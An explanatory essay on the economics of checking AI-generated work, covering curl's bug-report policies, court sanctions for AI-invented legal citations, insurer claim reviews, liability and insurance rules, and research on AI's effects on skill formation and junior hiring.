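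curl closed its reporting channel altogether for July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reported that the maintainers felt relieved within days and caught up on other work, and that no emergency occurred. He couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited. Support continued for paying customers, and he had thought that this might persuade more companies to sign up, but none did. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, copied the idea for almost three weeks in the autumn. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says that it also saw no emergencies.

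Closing a reporting channel blocks the best reports as well as the worst. In the autumn, somebody reported a high-severity flaw to curl, the first since 2023, and the team brought forward its next release to fix it (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If that report had been ready on 1 July, the person reporting it would have had to wait a month to send it. Because such flaws are so rare, two breaks without incident are weak evidence about the risk of delaying a report of one.

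Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes more people will share that work. A public report resembles the first reader's warning to the other nine in the example. It also gives attackers longer to use a flaw before the fix ships, so part of the burden moves from curl's maintainers to its users. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and says he sees no way around it.

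Asking for proof of a flaw puts more of the checking back on the person who reports it. The reporter can supply a short program that triggers the flaw, and a maintainer can run it instead of arguing about whether the flaw exists. These programs used to be hard to write, so they also showed that the reporter had put in some effort. Now AI can write one after a prompt or two. A working program still proves that something goes wrong in the code, but the reporter may not have thought about whether it matters.

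curl's current policy asks for some of that thought directly. Reporters have to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice" instead of pasting in a long AI-generated explanation. This costs a careful reporter a few minutes and spares the maintainers hundreds of lines of text. It is harder on people who know a lot about security but little English, and who may have been using AI to write to the maintainers at all.

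## Whether legal responsibility makes people check

curl's maintainers can only ask people to check their reports before sending them. A court can fine a lawyer who files an unchecked brief, which should give lawyers a reason to check. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the penalty, the chance that someone discovers the error, and the cost of the check.

### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

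Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to check an AI-drafted brief properly and can't bill the client for them. At $300 an hour, the check costs $900. There is a 10% chance that the brief contains a serious error, such as an invented case, and a 50% chance that the judge or the other side would notice it. If the penalty is $5,000, the expected loss from not checking is:

10% × 50% × $5,000 = $250

A lawyer who cares only about money skips the check. Even if someone were certain to notice the error, the expected loss would be only $500. The check pays for itself only if the penalty exceeds $18,000 or some other consequence makes up the difference.

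| What happens if someone notices the error | Expected loss | Is the $900 check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 penalty | $250 | No |
| $25,000 penalty | $1,250 | Yes |
| $5,000 penalty and $40,000 of lost future work | $2,250 | Yes |
| $5,000 penalty and a 20% chance of a suspension that costs $100,000 | $1,250 | Yes |

A small penalty can still justify a quick check. Looking up whether 20 cited cases exist might take 20 minutes and cost $100. If invented cases account for half of the $250 expected loss, or $125, it makes financial sense for the lawyer to look up the cited cases but not to spend three hours reading them. Modest fines should therefore reduce invented cases more than misquoted or misdescribed ones.

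In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment, the penalty can be set by dividing the harm by the chance of discovery. If a serious error does $10,000 of harm and courts discover half of such errors, the penalty should be $20,000. If not checking carries a 10% chance of a serious error, the lawyer then expects to lose $1,000 by not checking, which equals the expected harm.

Much of the harm can fall on the client. *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (Smyth, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited cases that don't exist. If an appeal is worth $200,000 to the client, a 5% chance of losing it this way is an expected loss of $10,000, or 40 times the lawyer's $250. The client can sue for malpractice, but has to pay another lawyer and show that the appeal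 would otherwise have succeeded.

### What courts do about invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Most of the people in the US cases aren't lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in the database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The threat of suspension can't deter someone who has no licence, and many of these people can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations.

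Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases of such filings by lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer and half were solo practices. Small practices make up much of the US profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless, but a solo lawyer has no colleague to catch a mistake.

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, ended in June 2023 with a $5,000 penalty for two lawyers and their firm. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers had used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. That made checking harder for them than for a lawyer with full access.

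Most lawyers in the database paid less than that, or nothing. Vaquill found a monetary penalty in 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers (27%), with a median penalty of $3,000. If the lawyer in the example faces a 27% chance of a $3,000 penalty after discovery, the expected loss falls from $250 to about $40. A few very large awards make the average penalty higher than the median.

The largest award was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Only $15,500 was a penalty, and the rest was the other side's legal fees (Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*). The court also dismissed the claims. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a US appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen faulty citations (ComplexDiscovery). In the example, the chance of a $15,000 fine alone would still not quite justify the three-hour check.

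Suspensions are a stronger threat. Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 cases (20%), though some were much milder than suspension. One US appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years (Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*).

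*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives figures from the database showing that the share of US cases with a recorded penalty fell by about half, although it describes the courts as losing patience.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| US cases | 524 | 668 |
| With a monetary penalty | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for professional discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

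People representing themselves made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so a change in who got caught doesn't explain the fall. Courts had probably not yet decided on penalties in some of the 2026 cases. Even so, the data don't show that the typical penalty has become much harsher. Penalties in a few headline cases have, and lawyers may pay more attention to those.

Penalties also depend on what the lawyer does after the error is discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Leniency for honest lawyers gets false citations corrected sooner, but it also reduces the penalty for failing to check.

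### Who notices the error

Nobody knows what share of invented citations courts discover. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented cases out of roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. But most of those 40 million cases may not have involved AI, and the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Opposing lawyers could catch many of the errors, but they don't always check for them. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half of the cases cited in a brief didn't exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed (UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*). A Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked the other side's citations, but didn't penalise him, according to the ABA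 Journal.

Courts can give opposing lawyers more reason to check citations by ordering whoever filed false ones to pay for the time spent. In one New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Such an award raises both the penalty for false citations and the chance that someone will discover them. It also compensates the opponents for part of the externality, since they did the checking that he skipped.

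### Lawyers who misjudged the risk

A lawyer who relies on a chatbot's memory of the law may face a higher chance of an error than the 10% in the example. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The best model, from mid-2024, got 1.2% of its citations wrong in the most obvious ways, such as naming a case that doesn't exist. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.6% wrong in these ways.

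If each citation is equally likely to be wrong, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad one at the lower error rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. At 74%, the expected loss from a $5,000 penalty is $1,850, which is enough to justify the $900 check. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower these chances, and newer models may make fewer errors.

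So some of these lawyers should have checked for selfish reasons alone. Pfefferkorn found that many hadn't understood that AI tools could get citations wrong. A lawyer who thinks the tools never make errors expects to lose nothing by not checking, whether the fine is $5,000 or $5 million. Telling that lawyer about the risk should help much more than raising the fine.

Other lawyers knew about the problem and carried on. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which lawyers submitted more than half of their fabricated citations after the issue had come up. Liu and colleagues also cite several lawyers who blamed a lack of time. A fine makes hurrying more expensive, but it doesn't give an overloaded lawyer more time to check.

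### Whether the penalties have worked

The number of US cases in Charlotin's database rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, despite the publicity around *Mata*. This doesn't show that penalties failed, because lawyers and litigants were using AI far more and judges had learned what to look for. Charlotin also only started the database in April 2025, so he may have missed earlier cases.

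Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, roughly measured AI use by running an AI detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints filed from 2019 to 2026. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the published test of the detector didn't cover legal text. But the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

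The US would have about 1,170 cases in 2026 at the pace of the year's first seven months, over 100 times as many as in 2023. AI use rose 18-fold by Shah and Levy's measure, which suggests that cases per AI-assisted filing rose about sixfold. This estimate is very uncertain because the 2023 figure for AI use comes from about two complaints out of 200, and most citations appear in later briefs, not in complaints. Better detection by judges and opponents could easily explain a sixfold rise even if people checked just as often.

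The trend then reversed. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 from the start of October to 23 November, a rate that would give about 200 for the full quarter. If AI use in court filings didn't fall between the first quarter and the third, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by at least 19%.

The recent counts will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between mid-October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those could date from October or November, so at least 33 were older. That is more than half the drop from the second quarter to the third. Judges may also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them, which would lower the counts because the database includes only decisions that discuss AI more than in passing.

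Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, not fear of penalties. The timing fits this explanation, but heavier penalties, such as the one in *Couvrette*, arrived at about the same time. Checking has also become cheaper. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, offers for this purpose. No available data separate the effects of better AI, heavier penalties and cheaper checking.

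The errors may also have become harder to see, so a fall in the number discovered doesn't by itself show that fewer are being made. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. This would be consistent with lawyers having started to check that cases exist without reading them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who, when told that his quotations weren't real, removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place.

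### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a court filing to vouch that its citations aren't fabricated, and that California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify them. These rules concern the result, which an opponent can test by looking up the cited cases. Other rules require only that a qualified person make the decision, and outsiders have a much harder time telling whether that person made any effort.

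In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Software checked whether Cigna covered each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the software passed the claim to one of the company's doctors, who could reject a whole batch at once without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

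That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. The insurer also predicted in internal documents that only about 5% of patients would appeal. If so, it had little reason to worry that wrong rejections would be discovered, and they could save it money.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews happened after treatment. Matching codes can be a good way to spot claims that a policy doesn't cover, and a doctor who reads the file may add nothing. But a patient who has already been treated can still get a bill that the insurer should have paid. The average review time also doesn't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

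Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including one that Cigna had ignored policy terms under which a medical director decides whether treatment is necessary. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support those claims.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

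The law requires more than a signature but sets no minimum review time. A doctor who glances at an AI summary and agrees with it might claim to have considered everything. An average review time of 1.2 seconds would be hard to defend, but 90 seconds might look respectable even if the doctor hadn't read the file. Regulators would need to examine the decisions themselves, for example by having other doctors redo a random sample. The law also generally doesn't apply to employers that pay for their workers' health care directly, because federal law governs those plans.

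### Blame without control

A human sign-off can also shift the blame for an error onto the person who signed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the people who oversee automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

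Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying. Blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves out the role of the people who designed the system and the pilots' training.

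The law can divide the blame for a fatal accident, as it did after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

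Vasquez could have watched the road, so the blame had some basis. The argument is stronger for a reviewer who has two minutes for a document that needs an hour. Raising that reviewer's penalty from $5,000 to $50,000 doesn't lead to more checking, because the reviewer has no more time to spend. The reviewer can refuse the work, ask for more pay to cover the risk, or sign and hope there are no errors. Only whoever sets the workload can allow enough time for a real check.

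### What the EU requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act puts some of the responsibility on the companies that build and use AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or price health insurance. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

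Under the Act, the developer is also expected to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. That may not achieve much by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. The duty to support overseers looks more useful, because a regulator could reasonably argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per decision has no support. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a minimum detection rate, so a lot will depend on how regulators interpret it.

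These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most consulting reports, translations and software fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

A narrower rule already gives publishers a reason to review AI text. Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest have had to label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that dislikes the label may well pay for a review, but the Act doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be.

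### Insurance for AI errors

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim over an AI error, and spending $8,000 on checking would cut that chance to 0.5%. The checking reduces the expected loss by $15,000, so an uninsured firm should pay for it. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges everyone the same premium, the firm saves $8,000 by dropping the checking.

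An insurer can restore the incentive by cutting premiums by at least $8,000 for firms that check, but it has to be able to tell which ones do. It can also make the firm pay the first part of any loss. In this example, the firm would have to pay more than $530,000 for checking to be worthwhile, so the policy would cover less than half of the loss.

Some insurers would rather not cover these losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. A wrong market figure in a consultant's report would normally fall under professional liability insurance instead. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability.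 It would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Insurers worry partly that a single flaw in a popular model, unlike an ordinary mistake by one consultant, could lead to thousands of claims at once.

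An exclusion gives a firm a stronger reason to check, because the firm bears the whole loss. But it leaves the people harmed by an error worse off if the firm can't pay them. A firm with $50,000 in assets can lose no more than that, however large the claim is. In the example, the check would then reduce the firm's expected loss by only $750, so the firm would skip the check even without insurance.

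Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them.

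Insurance should encourage developers and users to test their systems. It does less to encourage people to check individual documents, because an insurer can measure a model's error rate before selling a policy but can't easily watch an employee read a report. Lawyers' malpractice policies often exclude fines, so lawyers usually have to pay those themselves.

### Who should be liable

The argument for holding the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the AI) liable is that it decides where to use AI and how much time people get to check, and it keeps the savings from skipping the check. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

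But few customers will go to a tribunal over C$800, and many never notice the error. If one in 20 wronged customers complains, and the company compensates only those who do, it pays for 5% of the harm. A small deployer may also know very little about how often its AI makes mistakes.

The developer knows more about the model and can fix a fault once for all its users. If a $10 million improvement would save a million users $20 each, the developer should make it, but no single user would pay for it. The EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as money lost on an investment based on a wrong figure.

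The objection to making developers liable is that they don't know whether a user wants a bedtime story or a court filing, and can't check each output for its purpose. Making developers pay for all losses would also remove users' reason to check. Courts can reduce this problem by awarding careless users less compensation. Pfefferkorn suggests a more modest responsibility for companies that sell legal AI tools, which is to keep their marketing from overshadowing their warnings.

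The signing professional is often the last person who can stop an error, and has the training to recognise it. Naming one person also prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked. But a professional who is responsible for a faulty document isn't always penalised. A Delaware court found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented citations, but fined only two. The third was a local lawyer who said that he had received the filing at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

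Elish's objection applies most strongly here, because the professional may not control the deadline or the choice of AI tool. The lawyer who removed the quotation marks chaired his firm's committee on AI. According to Brinsa, the firm already had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff, and the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but not the firm. The decision was probably fair in his case, since he knew the risks and had a second chance to check. But if courts generally spare firms that have a policy, firms will have a strong incentive to write one but much less incentive to give their lawyers three hours to check a brief.

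## How firms lose the people who can check

Giving a lawyer three hours to check a brief achieves little if the lawyer can't recognise a misdescribed case. Lawyers mostly learn to do this as juniors, by finding and reading cases themselves, and AI now does much of that work. Firms could pay for training to replace the lost practice, but the people they train may take the skill to a competitor.

### Who pays to train a checker

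In 1964 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from firm-specific training, which helps only at the current one. Judging whether a market figure is plausible is a general skill, while knowing which of the firm's databases is out of date is a firm-specific one. As Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002) explain in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, Becker argued that firms in a competitive labour market will pay for specific training but not general training, because other firms can hire away anyone with general skills.

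Professional firms have trained juniors because the juniors' routine work covered the cost. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. The associate learns while earning the firm money. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income but still has to pay to train the associate.

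Suppose it takes two years to train an analyst to check market reports. The numbers are invented.

| Per year of training | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's salary | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Senior staff's time spent teaching | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Value of the junior's work | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Net cost to the firm | $0 | $60,000 |

With AI, training costs the firm $120,000 over the two years. If the trained analyst is then worth $150,000 a year to any consultancy, competitors will offer close to that, and the firm has to match them or lose the analyst. Either way it never recovers the $120,000. Yet the training is worthwhile overall. If the analyst would otherwise have produced $70,000 a year in another job, the extra $80,000 pays for the training in 18 months.

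Becker answered that workers pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. Here the junior would have to live on $10,000 a year, which few people could do without rich parents.

Real labour markets are less competitive than this. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) surveys theories and evidence that firms pay for general training because the labour market is imperfect. For example, a rival that can't tell how good an analyst is at checking may offer only $130,000. The firm can then match the offer, keep $20,000 a year, and recover its training costs if the analyst stays for six years. Kessler and Lülfesmann show that a firm also has more reason to teach general skills when it can teach firm-specific ones.

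A subsidy could cover the loss. According to Garicano, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. In the example, the refund could reach $63,000 a year, which would be enough. However, a certificate doesn't guarantee that the analyst can find errors.

Garicano and Luis Rayo model the bargain between juniors and seniors in *Training in the Age of AI*. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training people is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may stop.

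If the expert produces $150,000 and the novice $50,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If AI improves until a novice must produce $75,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. But if AI also raises the expert's output to $225,000, the ratio returns to 3. Better AI therefore threatens training mainly when it matches novices' output without making experts much more productive.

### Endoscopists without their AI

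Firms can run short of checkers if experienced staff lose skill, novices fail to gain it, or firms hire fewer novices. The strongest evidence is that AI keeps novices from gaining skill, which researchers have tested in randomised experiments. The fall in junior hiring is well documented, but researchers disagree about its cause. The evidence that AI causes experts to lose skill is the weakest.

Much of the concern about experts comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without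 AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Doctors call this percentage the adenoma detection rate, but it doesn't show what share of the existing adenomas they found.

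The doctors also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose by 74%. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the workload might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also saw the largest falls, as you would expect if those rates were partly due to luck.

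The results from days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. In earlier trials, AI had raised the detection rate by about 8 points. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials already depended on it.

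Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had practised for nearly 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have concentrated less on days without AI, which Budzyń and colleagues consider likely. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they knew the AI would not return.

### Programmers learning a new library

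In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A random half had access to a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale (p = 0.01), a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 17%. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* puts the averages at around 50% with AI and 65% without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

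The gap was largest on questions about debugging, one of the skills people need to check AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think programmers without AI did better on these because they got more practice debugging. The median programmer ran into three errors during the tasks without AI, and one with it.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
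|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. So the table doesn't show that telling a novice to ask questions would double their score.

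Having the AI write everything was the fastest approach, but it was only 2.5 minutes faster than asking it about concepts. A junior developer with an output target may still prefer it, because the time saved helps them meet the target now and the missing skill may not matter until they have to check someone else's code.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to the Trio library rather than to programming. They took the quiz straight away, and nobody tested whether the gap would last after a few months of using Trio at work. Current coding agents do far more than the chat assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

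*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though some of them may have asked because they were worse at the puzzles to begin with.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, had more mixed results. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newcomers who reached one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those who shifted further towards AI-like practice performed better without AI. The study's explanation is that contests that ban AI select the people who used it to learn.

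Employers could use a similar test to find juniors who can check AI's work, but they would have to supervise the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

These studies show that AI can reduce learning, but they don't measure how much it has reduced learning across the workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the experiments measuring what people can do without AI are small, and that AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learn.

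### Fewer junior jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

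Firms mostly reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer, not by dismissing more. This could create what Catalini, Hui and Wu call the "missing junior loop", in which firms still have experienced checkers but few people learning to replace them.

The next table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes after accounting for other explanations. It uses data from firms with records going back to 2018.

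| Adjusted for | Gap in young workers' employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. With that adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point gap to none. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to determine which estimate is right.

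Timing is another problem, because exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic and their relative decline began before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020, about 13 points reversed the earlier boom. The other 17 took young workers in these jobs below their pre-pandemic position, so a return to normal explains less than half of the fall.

Other researchers find a larger role for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data and still found a link. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard also saw early-career employment fall in Denmark, but that the firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised their work instead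 of cutting staff.

The payroll data may also exaggerate the national change, since they overrepresent large firms. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data and only 2 in a large census survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. Those industries produce many of the reports, code and analyses that need expert checking.

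Some patterns do suggest that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment. The fall was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and in the states that use AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the fall, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

Job counts also don't show changes in what juniors learn at work. In the model from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow later growth even if no junior jobs disappear, because fewer novices work alongside the best experts. People may also learn less from code review when the reviewer ends up correcting their AI tool instead of teaching them.

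### When AI speeds up training

AI can also help novices learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that call-centre workers solved 15% more problems on average with an AI assistant, with larger gains for less experienced staff. During outages, workers who had used the assistant were still faster than before they had it. Their speed during outages is better evidence of learning than their speed with the AI, but answering customers' questions is different from finding hidden errors in a report.

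If AI does speed up learning, firms can hire fewer juniors without running out of experts. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, the number of juniors a firm needs for each senior in the long run is:

share of seniors who leave each year ÷ (share of juniors who stay × chance that a junior learns enough to become senior)

Suppose 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave a firm each year, and each junior who stays has a 10% chance of learning enough to become a senior. To replace the seniors who leave, the firm needs 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) = 1.25 juniors per senior. If AI doubles the chance of learning enough to 20%, the firm needs only 0.63 juniors per senior.

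If AI makes staff more productive without helping them learn faster, the ratio eventually returns to 1.25. But firms may first freeze junior hiring, which creates a "lost cohort" with little chance to learn. This would lead to a shortage of seniors and then a rush to hire juniors again. In the example, a firm that starts with 100 seniors and adds none for three years has 73 left.

A firm would need more juniors if they learned more slowly because AI did their work. If their annual chance of becoming senior falls from 10% to 5%, the firm needs 2.5 juniors per senior, twice as many as before. Each junior also costs more to train, because AI now does the work that used to pay for the training.

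## Where automated checks can replace human ones

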